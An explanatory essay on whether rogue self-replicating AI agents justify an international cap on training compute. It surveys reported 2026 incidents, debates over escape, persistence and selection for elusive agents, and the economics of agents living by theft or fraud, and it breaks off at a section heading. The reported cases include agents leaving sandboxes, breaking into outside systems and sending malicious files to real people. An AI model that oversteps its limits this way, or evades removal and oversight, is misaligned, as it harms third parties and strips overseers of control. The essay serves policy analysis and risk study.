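# Are rogue self-replicating AI agents dangerous enough to justify a global cap on training compute?

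## What rogue replication is and what a compute cap would limit

Rogue replication is the spread of AI agents that copy themselves onto new computers, pay for or seize the resources they run on, and answer to no person or organisation. People cite it as one of several reasons to limit AI development worldwide. One such limit could be a training-compute cap, an international ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a single model. Whether the danger justifies the cap depends partly on what such agents could do and partly on the cap itself, which would restrict the training of large models rather than the spread of agents.

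The question became public in 2026. In May Palisade Research, a US group, reported that AI models had broken into computers and copied themselves onto them. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) presented this as the first known demonstration. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* reported his warning alongside several researchers' doubts. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, also found experts who questioned whether such a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) was feasible. On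 12 October two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), wrote in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026).

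Much of this dispute is about model size. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that the takeover scenario was "completely unrealistic" because today's smart models need massive data centres just to run. Zhou and Freeman studied models small enough for ordinary hardware and found that they could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when stringing them together. Both sides have a point as of October 2026, because the most capable models are hard to host and the smaller ones are not yet capable enough.

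### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself (weights, software and instructions) on another machine. Moving the file is easier than getting the copy to run. Ten billion weights at two bytes each take up 20 gigabytes, which a home internet connection can transfer, but the agent has replicated only if the copy runs, which requires enough memory and the right software on the new machine.

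In computer security, a worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human input. An ordinary worm follows a routine its author wrote in advance. An AI worm, as Zhou and Freeman describe it, could work out how to use an unfamiliar device, and could either carry its weights with it or download them again from a public site.

A rogue agent is one that no person or organisation controls, however mild or vicious its behaviour. Newspapers use the word more broadly. Headlines called the agent in the Hugging Face incident "rogue", but Alan Woodward, an expert Scientific American consulted, denied that it was really running amok; it was pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark, far too aggressively. It was not rogue in the strict sense either, because it ran on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI could stop it. An agent that quietly sold translations to pay its hosting bill would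 be rogue if nobody controlled it.

To keep going, such an agent would need more than self-replication. Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, is the wider ability to obtain resources, make copies, survive attempts at removal and adjust to new conditions without human help. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights (getting them out of the developer's computers), replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Only an agent running on a closed model would need to exfiltrate its weights, which would mean getting past the developer's security, because anyone can already download and run the weights of an open-weight model.

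The term ARA comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), in which Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents and tested them on 12 tasks relevant to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on the harder ones. Those results are now dated, but the paper's caution about them still bears on the cap. Kinniment and colleagues did not think the tests could rule out ARA in the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests during training. By "next generation" they meant models with something like a hundred times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method).

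Capability is whether a system can do something if it tries, and propensity is whether it tries. Most replication experiments test capability, because the researchers tell the agent to spread and watch how far it gets. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, criticized the Anthropic work because the researchers had explicitly told their programs to spread and had left the target machines without any login. Telling the programs to spread is acceptable in a test of capability, though it means the test gives no information about propensity. The missing logins are a real weakness, because a replicating agent would have to get into guarded machines.

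Evidence of how readily agents misbehave on their own has to come from tests in which nobody told them to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested seven models in 122 runs with internet access. According to Scientific American, it found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, spread across 10 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Some agents contacted real people with malicious files, and some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. About one run in twelve is a substantial rate of overstepping, but none of these actions was an attempt by a model to move its own weights elsewhere.

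Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, attributed the summer's incidents to training. He told Gulf News that agents in one incident had coordinated because their developers had rewarded them for communicating. He may well be right, and his explanation is a fair objection to describing the agents as rebelling. It is less reassuring about the danger itself, because an agent that copied itself to finish an assigned task would be as hard to remove as one that copied itself for any other reason.

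### Four events that go by one name

Reports of AI "escapes" in 2026 ran together events that differ in where the model was running and who could have stopped it.

In a break-in, an agent gets into outside systems without permission. Anthropic disclosed in July that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had done this during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier to reach it. The agents in the British runs did not have to defeat one either, since the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and they never left the environment it had built for them.

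A break-out occurs when an AI agent leaves its sandbox, a walled-off set of computers. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and then attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Full escape goes further, because the model itself runs on hardware that nobody supervises. The OpenAI agents did not manage this. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains, their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers even while their commands reached other companies' networks. Such an agent can do damage at a distance, but its developer can stop it by shutting down the machines it runs on, which is no longer possible after a full escape. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Gulf News how a full escape might happen. An agent intent on its goal contacts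 a cloud provider and finds a way to run there. The provider leaves it alone, either because the bill is paid or because whoever pays has not noticed the agent. The agent could then hack more hardware or find money, such as Bitcoin, to rent it.

The remaining case is deliberate release, in which a person sets an agent loose. The model needs no tendency to go rogue, because the person supplies the goal, and if its weights are open, it doesn't have to break out and nobody has to steal it. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI going rogue by itself. An agent that its owner can still recall is a weapon rather than a rogue agent. It becomes rogue when the owner abandons it or can no longer recall it, and removing it then poses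 the same problem as removing an agent that escaped unaided.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three cases from that summer on the same level of its scale for loss of control, including one from the British tests, where internet access was permitted. This grouping is reasonable for grading how far agents exceeded their instructions, but too coarse for assessing replication. A break-out requires skills that an agent with an open connection never has to show, and neither breaking out nor using an open connection puts a copy of the model on someone else's hardware.

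The events also call for different precautions. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that the Hugging Face hack was an example of negligence. If so, better sandboxes would prevent much of what happened there, but they wouldn't stop someone from downloading an open-weight model at home and telling it to spread.

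### Training compute, and what a cap on it forbids

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A standard rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word. The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The model first processes the token, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to compute how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

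Under this rule, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand data-centre chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about three and a half days. A model a tenth of the size, trained on ten times as much text, would need the same total, so a limit on FLOP is not a limit on size. The rule is an approximation. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, only that fraction counts. Training by trial and error, in which the model generates many attempts and learns from those that score well, also requires compute to generate the attempts.

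A training-compute cap would forbid anyone from training a model with more FLOP than a set limit. Proposals differ on where to set the limit but share a rationale: models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and large training runs need so much hardware that inspectors can hope to find it.

A cap on training compute would not restrict what people do with a model after training. Running the 10-billion-parameter model takes only the two forward operations per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token of output. It would have to produce about 6 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. Copying the model takes no training compute, so a thousand copies on a thousand machines add nothing to the total that the cap restricts. A cap would therefore not remove any existing model or recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

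A cap would barely limit modification either. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text, might use 100 million tokens. For the same model that is 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one part in 20,000 of the original run, so the model's total would hardly change even if a treaty counted it. This matters because Kinniment and colleagues expected in 2023 that fine-tuning existing models could produce substantially more competent agents, even if it did not aim at replication. Their hundredfold step was also in effective compute, which better training methods raise without increasing the number of operations that a cap restricts.

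### What a case for the cap has to establish

Someone may favour a compute cap for reasons unrelated to replication, but a case based on rogue agents holds only if three claims are all true.

To justify a cap, the harm from rogue replication must be grave enough. That harm requires several steps: agents replicate outside the laboratory, their population grows, people fail to remove it, and the survivors do serious damage. The chances of these steps multiply, so if, for illustration, each of the first three had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of a lasting population would be one in eight. The case for a cap also depends on how much harm replication adds to what people would do with the same models anyway. Possible harms differ by orders of magnitude. According to Gulf News, Amodei warned of a botnet that might cause billions of dollars in damage, with more to come if AI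 grew more powerful without guardrails. Insurers and governments have faced losses of that size before, and such a loss supports a different policy from a permanent loss of human control.

The cap must also prevent the harm, or at least make it much less likely, so the dangerous model has to be one that would not exist under the cap. A model of 30 billion parameters, the upper end of the small models that Zhou and Freeman have in mind, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule above. If a model of that kind can sustain itself in the wild, a cap set higher than that figure would not stop anyone from training it. The cap might still slow its arrival, since developers often improve small models by training them on the output of large ones, but this effect is indirect and harder to show. The more severe the harm, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify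 a cap, but the cap still has to reduce the risk.

Finally, a cap is justified only if no less burdensome measure would work as well. A cap requires spending on inspections and gives up the benefits of larger models. Other ways to lower the same risk include more secure test environments, closer guarding of model weights, checks on who rents cloud computers, and faster repair of vulnerable devices. These measures also take money and time. Schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch software and build defences, according to Gulf News, and defences that are ready only after the agents arrive can't replace a measure that would have delayed them.

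## The view that replication in the wild is a point of no return

Some researchers think that once AI agents can survive and multiply without human oversight, people will never get rid of them and will gradually lose control to them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued this in a 2024 essay while he was at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. He was mainly concerned about agents with the full set of abilities for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which includes adapting when people try to remove them.

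### How one release could become permanent

The argument begins with a model that can support itself. Someone steals its weights, or its developer publishes them. Segerie thought almost anyone could then turn the model into a rogue agent. By then file-sharing networks would hold the weights, and nobody could delete every copy. The point about deletion is true of open-weight models even if the rest of the argument is wrong.

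The agent must then earn enough to pay for its computing. Segerie's example is a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, rented for a dollar an hour. An agent that can earn a dollar an hour without help can keep running. To multiply, it has to earn more. Suppose each new copy needs a month's rent in advance, or $720. An agent that earns $1.10 an hour saves ten cents an hour and needs 300 days to pay for a second copy. At two dollars an hour it needs 30 days, and if every copy does equally well, the population doubles each month. Segerie thought the number of agents would probably level off, but that they would remain, like an endemic virus.

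A purge that removed 99.9% of 10,000 copies would still leave ten, and Segerie argued that the agents need to persist in only one place to spread again. Some might lie dormant on private computers, and anyone who had kept the weights could start a new agent, so restarting every machine at the big cloud providers would not eliminate them all. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, finds the scenario unrealistic with today's models but accepts this part of the reasoning. He told Gulf News that if models could copy themselves onto other systems, people would shut one down in one place only for it to appear in Russia, where they could not reach it. Still, a survivor can start again only if the conditions that let it spread the first time still hold and a single agent can manage without help from others.

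A more drastic remedy would be to shut down the internet. Segerie pointed out that the world's logistics depend on it, so a long shutdown would in effect starve the cities, and even that might not work. He concluded that complete eradication would do far too much harm. He also expected capable AI to speed up research and economic growth while also doing damage, which would give people reasons to continue with it.

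A society that refuses to pay for eradicating the agents has decided that it would rather live with them. People already live with many things they cannot eradicate. The philosopher Maarten Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that smallpox is the only human disease people have wiped out. A permanent population of rogue agents would therefore be a catastrophe only if it did grave harm from the start or became more dangerous with time. Segerie expected the second, because selection would favour the copies best at preserving themselves and gaining power.

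Segerie put the probability of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60% if agents achieve full adaptation, including the ability to hide successfully and to resist shutdown. The figure doesn't account for how likely agents are to get that far. Someone who accepted it and thought agents had an even chance of reaching that point would put the overall risk at 30%. Segerie offered the 60% as a personal judgement, without a calculation.

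He was less alarmed about agents that could replicate but adapt only partly. He thought early versions would probably be crude and that people could stop them if they caused enough disruption, though the response to Covid left him unsure how competent the effort would be. He did not expect the first agents capable of ARA to kill everyone, but he feared the next generation much more. Asked how long people had to prepare, he said he did not know but guessed six months to five years.

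### How selection would act on rogue agents

Natural selection requires three conditions, usually credited to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, they must pass on their differences, and some variants must survive or reproduce better than others. These conditions don't require living cells. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection could also act on AI agents, and that the most successful agents would probably have undesirable traits. In his view, agents may persist better if they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

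Among rogue agents, variation could mean differences in instructions, tools, stored notes or tuned weights. For example, one agent might spend all its income on renting machines, while another saved some for spare copies. Inheritance would come from copying the files, so a new agent would start with everything its parent had, including notes on what had worked. Differential survival would occur because some agents would pay their bills, avoid notice and find new machines more reliably than others. After many rounds of copying, most of the remaining agents would be descended from the more reliable ones.

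Attempts at removal could speed this up. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 agents happen to behave in a way that makes them harder to find. A search removes 99% of the ordinary agents and half of the elusive ones, which leaves 99 ordinary and 50 elusive. The elusive share has risen from 1% to about 34%. A second, equally effective search leaves roughly one ordinary agent and 25 elusive ones, so almost all the survivors are elusive. But the population has also fallen from 10,000 to 26, so selection for resistance is dangerous only if the survivors can rebuild before people find a better way to search.

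All of this could happen without any agent wanting to survive. Writers on the subject call a trait "selfish" because of its effects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, even an AI that helps people build smarter but less interpretable AIs behaves selfishly, because it leaves people with less control. Segerie stressed that selection would act on goals as well as abilities, since agents whose goals led them to protect themselves would leave more copies than other agents. He mentioned simulated organisms that evolved to play dead when threatened with elimination.

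Hendrycks was describing a broader process than the spread of escaped agents. He argued that competition between companies already puts Darwinian pressure on AI, because firms adopt whatever works and drop the rest. Segerie applied the argument to agents in the wild, where it is more convincing because no customer or developer decides which agents get copied.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made the argument more carefully in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026). Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they distinguish two ways this could happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and the systems that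 persist and spread best become more common. Rogue replication would be an ecosystem scenario. Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, has been a small-scale example for decades. Boudry notes that it has produced parasites, deception and arms races, all safely inside a sandbox.

The biologists think that danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. It adds that AI and people use the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some that people need to live. The comparison in TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* suits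 this view, because an invasive species needs neither hostility nor great intelligence to do harm. It spreads because little in its new surroundings holds it back, and once it is widespread, people usually have to manage it rather than remove it.

### Exact copies do not vary

The main objection to the selection argument is that computers copy files exactly. A bacterium makes occasional errors when it copies its DNA, and selection acts on the differences these errors produce. A thousand perfect copies of one agent would all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so selection could not improve them. Errors in transmission would not help much, because standard checks catch most of them, and a random change to a working program is far more likely to break it than to improve it. To evolve, agents would need a way to change themselves and still function.

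Müller and his co-authors reply that AI would not have to wait for lucky accidents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could pass on traits acquired during its lifetime and could improve itself by design. An agent might notice that one kind of job pays badly, rewrite its own instructions to avoid it, and pass the new instructions to its copies. Living things cannot do this with their genes, which is one reason these researchers expect AI to evolve faster than biological organisms.

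The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that both sides of this dispute discuss, is already close to the required mechanism. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version works. The agents' coding ability improves along with their scores. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, which were sets of programming problems, and that none of the agents reproduced on their own in the wild. He is right that this is breeding rather than blind selection. But the system answers the narrower objection about exact copies, because it shows that a language model can produce variants of an agent that still work, and some that work better.

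It is much less clear how capable such changes could make a rogue agent. Rewriting instructions takes little compute and leaves the underlying model intact, but it doesn't make the model more intelligent. Changing the weights could do more, but it requires more hardware than running the model does, and a way to tell improvements from mistakes. The Darwin Gödel Machine had ready-made tests for that, whereas an agent in the wild would have to devise its own or learn from which of its copies died. It might instead adopt a better open-weight model when one came out, but then human developers would be supplying the most important variation. Selection for caution, persistence and economical use of resources therefore seems plausible with fairly modest agents, but selection that made them capable of overpowering humanity would require much more.

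Müller, Steels and Szathmáry nevertheless consider the threat close. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and another, by Palisade Research, in which models broke into other machines to copy themselves. They acknowledge that neither result came from evolution, and say only that such abilities allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Copying of this kind would supply the inheritance that selection needs, but would not by itself produce useful differences between the copies.

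### Domesticated or feral

Boudry's second objection concerns the direction of selection. He argues that today's AI is domesticated, because companies, regulators and customers favour systems that are obedient and helpful, and developers retrain the ones that misbehave. Evolution under those conditions produces something more like a dog than a wolf. He also doubts that intelligence brings a desire for power. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control.

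The biologists answer that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which have no bearing on whether the farmer stays in charge. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans have been able to control animals because of a gap in cognitive ability. The biologists add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behavior in tests, which may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Developers also don't make all the choices, because once weights are public, hobbyists, competitors and criminals can alter them and keep the versions they like. Boudry accepts that criminals may breed vicious AI, but he calls this selection by bad people rather than blind evolution, and compares open models to medieval crops, which countless farmers shaped in different directions.

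This is a good answer to the claim that AI in general is evolving out of control, but a much weaker one to Segerie, whose argument starts after an agent has escaped its breeders. Boudry grants a large part of that argument. In *The Selfish Machine*, written with the philosopher Simon Friederich, he agreed that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without supervision could pose a grave danger to human societies. In the later essay he says that AI will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or on purpose, and that feral agents would probably be very hard to eradicate.

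Boudry disagrees with Segerie about what happens next. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning for good. He points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that feral agents would have to contend with obedient AIs that people had set to hunt them. He thinks the outcome would be worse only if a rogue AI improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond. One of his readers added that feral dogs, though no longer bred by people, are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. An escaped agent would likewise start with the habits its developer had trained into it, and selection would take time to remove them.

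Segerie and Boudry agree that a feral population might be permanent, but disagree about whether defenders could keep pace with it. Segerie's 60% estimate depends on defenders falling behind. The history of biological arms races gives some reason to doubt that they would, but parasites do not redesign themselves on purpose, and the computer viruses Boudry cites have never been able to reason about the people removing them.

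### The warnings of 2026

This was mostly an argument among specialists until 2026, when Amodei's September forecast brought a version of it to a much larger audience. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) based its warning on the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. In the central passage, quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), Amodei feared that in six months to a year a swarm of this kind might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some news reports gave the figure as billions. He expected the possible damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

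The agents' strange behavior in July explains his concern. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared what they learned. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments that might help the group. Yet the incident is weak evidence for the persistence Amodei predicted, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off. Sabin also notes that OpenAI had disabled the agents' safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous activity) for the test.

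Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to keep running, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company can monitor and cut off a commercial model, and attackers who use an open one still have to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". It would restrain most criminals, but not the agent Segerie describes, which earns the money to pay for its own computing. The dispute therefore depends on whether such an agent can exist.

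Other experts questioned the word "entire". The internet runs on millions of routers from different makers with different operating systems, and Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that this diversity is a defence. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi replied in effect that a disaster need not involve the whole internet. He is probably right, and Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. But such an attack could do enormous damage and still end within weeks, so it would not have to be a point of no return.

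Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is still unresolved. An early scare came in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence was the cause. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations instead pointed to a software bug, a shortage of network capacity and a router installation.

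Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, came closer than Amodei to saying that people would lose control. He told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could extract its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism reported his statement alongside objections from Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security. O'Reilly thought that the test machines were much easier to attack than a company network with even moderate monitoring, and that an intruder would be very easy to notice if it had to send 100 gigabytes to every new machine. Even if an AI made thousands of copies, Ladish's conclusion would hold only if people could not find them or could not accept the consequences of removing them. Palisade's experiment tested neither condition.

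### From no return to a treaty

If the danger becomes irreversible at some point, people have to act before then. Segerie thought this would be hard, because until that point AI would be mostly beneficial and there would be little evidence of danger. He was most uncertain about whether convincing warnings would come in time. Because a model released in one country can spread to all of them, a national law would not be enough. He therefore made a non-proliferation treaty a priority, and with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio he published an article calling for red lines against creating systems that can replicate entirely on their own.

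Müller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But they go further than the declaration, writing in their reply that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Taken literally, this rule would justify almost any restriction as long as one expert was worried enough, and it doesn't help in choosing between restrictions. The declaration's original wording is the better guide because it requires measures to be cost-effective.

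They favour central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and they want that control to be complete because imperfect control would select for agents that escape it. Boudry, despite his objections, also thinks self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be banned outright. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that before regulators can control replication, they need a repeatable way to decide when a system has become evolvable enough to require such control.

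Amodei instead wants AI companies, and then governments, to coordinate on how quickly capabilities advance, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he briefly raised the possibility of a global pause while governments settled on a pace, but called such an agreement "unlikely". He also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as they can.

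None of these proposals is yet a cap on training compute. A non-proliferation treaty would restrict who may build, hold or publish models with a dangerous ability, however much compute they took to train, whereas a cap would limit training compute regardless of what the model could do. A very large model in a closely guarded data centre might comply with the treaty but exceed the cap, while a small open-weight model that could keep itself running on rented hardware might breach the treaty but fall under the cap.

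To justify a cap on training compute, holders of this view must also assume that the dangerous abilities come mainly from large training runs. Segerie was not sure that they do. In 2024 he observed that open-source developers lagged somewhat in compute but not much in technique, and he feared the consequences if data or technique turned out to be the real bottleneck. The attack on Hugging Face gives that fear some support. According to Franzen, OpenAI traced the attack mainly to an internal research model that was more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol but roughly comparable in scale.

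## The view that rogue agents would stay marginal

Rogue agents could be impossible to eradicate and still not matter much. Spam and ordinary malware do steady damage that people tolerate. The arguments for expecting the same of rogue agents come from AI research, economics and computer security, and they are independent, so the others could hold even if one is wrong.

### Falling behind the laboratories

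In a reply to Segerie's 2024 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a rogue agent would have to do too many things at once. It would have to survive on the fringes of society while people kept trying to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models, with far less computing power. If it grew large enough to spend large sums, it would have to fool the police and withstand the scrutiny that any large operation attracts.

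Each of these tasks makes the others harder. A small agent is difficult to find but has little compute to spend on improving itself. If it grows to get more, it becomes easier to detect and shut down, as Ngo pointed out.

Rogue agents could have far less compute than AI laboratories. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model in three months on 100,000 chips. A rogue population with 1,000 equally good chips would need 25 years for the same training run, even if it used them for nothing else. In practice it would need longer, because its chips would be scattered and linked by slow connections.

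Just running a leading model is expensive. Hjalmar Wijk, who debated the point with Ngo, assumed that a model with 10 terabytes of weights would run on 20 servers with eight high-end chips each. At the dollar an hour per chip in Segerie's example, the servers would cost about $1.4 million a year. They might produce 15,000 tokens a second, enough for a few hundred agents to work at once, but a single agent would need nearly as many servers, because the model has to fit in the chips' memory. Ngo thought that agents spending millions of dollars on compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and that there are many ways to detect and suppress such organisations.

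Ngo was more worried about models that people deploy on purpose. While rogue agents struggled to survive, companies would be giving sensitive work, such as AI research, to millions of other models, some of them possibly misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Those models would already have the compute and access that a rogue agent lacked. He compared the situation to a race between the United States and China to invent a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs. North Korea's weapons programme might still be a problem, but a smaller one, and if the two powers had the will to end their race, they could deal with North Korea too.

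Ngo limited this argument to models of roughly human ability or slightly above it. He thought superintelligent agents could manage all these tasks together, and that their replication would be "pretty terrible". The argument therefore holds only if some time passes between the first agents that can survive in the wild and the first that could overpower the people hunting them, and if the laboratories and their defensive tools pull ahead during that time.

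The best reply is that the laboratories might not keep advancing. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, worried that people would want to slow AI development and that rogue agents might then overtake the laboratories. He guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. This complicates the case for a compute cap based on rogue agents, because a cap would hold back the models that are supposed to stay ahead of those agents. It also gives supporters of a cap a reason to act before any rogue population exists.

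Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on a pause could easily throttle rogue agents too. That doesn't follow as readily as he suggested, because the two tasks involve different hardware. Inspectors could enforce a pause by watching a limited number of very large data centres, whereas throttling rogue agents would require them to track small rentals and privately owned chips all over the world. One participant in the debate had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without any identity check. Wijk thought that human-level rogue agents might be difficult to shut down completely, though he agreed that governments could limit their scale and deny them access to most chips.

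Rogue agents might also keep up without doing their own research. Segerie expected the open-source community to keep finding ways to shrink models and spread them over several machines, and a rogue agent could adopt each improvement as it appeared. It would then stay a roughly constant interval behind the laboratories instead of falling further behind. Ngo's conclusion still holds if agents that far behind are harmless, but whether they are depends on whom they attack. An agent would have to beat the best models that defenders have to take over the world, but it could break into a neglected server by beating only whatever protects that server.

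### Competition from legal firms

One reader of Segerie's essay thought that rogue agents would run out of money because companies would be selling the same work. If an agent can earn more than its computing costs, as Segerie assumes, a company can rent chips, run the same model and keep the difference. Other companies will do the same, lowering the price of AI work as they offer more of it and raising the rent on chips as they use more of them. They stop expanding when the difference covers only their overheads and an ordinary profit.

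Let *w* be what an hour of the model's work earns, *r* the rent for the chip it runs on, and *k* a legal firm's overheads and ordinary profit per hour. Competition pushes *w* − *r* down to *k*. An outlaw faces the same *w* and *r* but also has to spend some amount *h* on staying hidden, so

outlaw's surplus = *w* − *r* − *h* = *k* − *h*

An agent might at first earn $2 an hour on a chip that rents for $1. After companies enter the market, it might earn $1.55 an hour and pay $1.50 in rent. A profit of five cents an hour is enough for an efficient firm, but a rogue agent that also spends ten cents an hour on hiding loses five cents an hour, so it can't pay for a second copy and will eventually be unable to keep the first one running.

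The argument assumes that outlaws and firms sell in the same markets, that they pay the same for compute, and that new firms can enter freely. A shortage of chips would not help the outlaw, because firms would bid up the rent and the chips' owners would collect the surplus. Big firms also get bulk discounts and buy capacity in advance, which further disadvantages small buyers. But the outlaw pays no taxes, staff or shareholders, so it can spend *k* on hiding, and if hiding is cheap it can survive even in a competitive market. Prices also take time to adjust, so a new model might earn a good surplus for a while.

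Theft is a more serious problem for the argument. An agent running on a stolen chip pays no rent, so in the example it would earn $1.45 an hour after the cost of hiding. As firms bid up the price of compute, stealing it becomes more profitable. *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, describes a prototype virus that runs its AI model on the graphics chips of the computers it infects. Such an agent doesn't rent compute, so companies can't outbid it.

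However, people guard things that become valuable. An owner who could rent out a chip for $1.50 an hour has a reason to notice that somebody else is using it. A writer who took up Ngo's case in 2026 argued that chips able to run leading models would therefore be poor targets, and that the operator of a hijacked data centre would switch it off and reset everything. That would leave rogue agents with hardware worth too little for anyone to watch, such as cheap household devices.

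Such devices can't earn much from legitimate work. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter's account of the Anthropic experiments, reports that a 26-billion-parameter model spread over 15 Android TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At a dollar per million tokens, the 15 boxes together would earn roughly three cents a day.

Fraud and extortion also avoid the competition, because a swindler doesn't have to offer victims a better price than a law-abiding company. An agent would still have rivals, since human criminals can run the same models and would go after the same victims. The economic argument is therefore strong against an agent that supports itself by working, as in Segerie's example, but much weaker against one that steals. Surviving rogue agents would probably live mainly by crime, which would make each of them more harmful but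 also give the police and banks a reason to pursue them.

The reader who proposed the argument found little comfort in it. Companies competing in this way would let their own agents set up new copies and learn from their earnings. Managers could still shut the agents down, but there would be no obvious point at which anyone would decide the practice had gone too far.

### What security practitioners doubt

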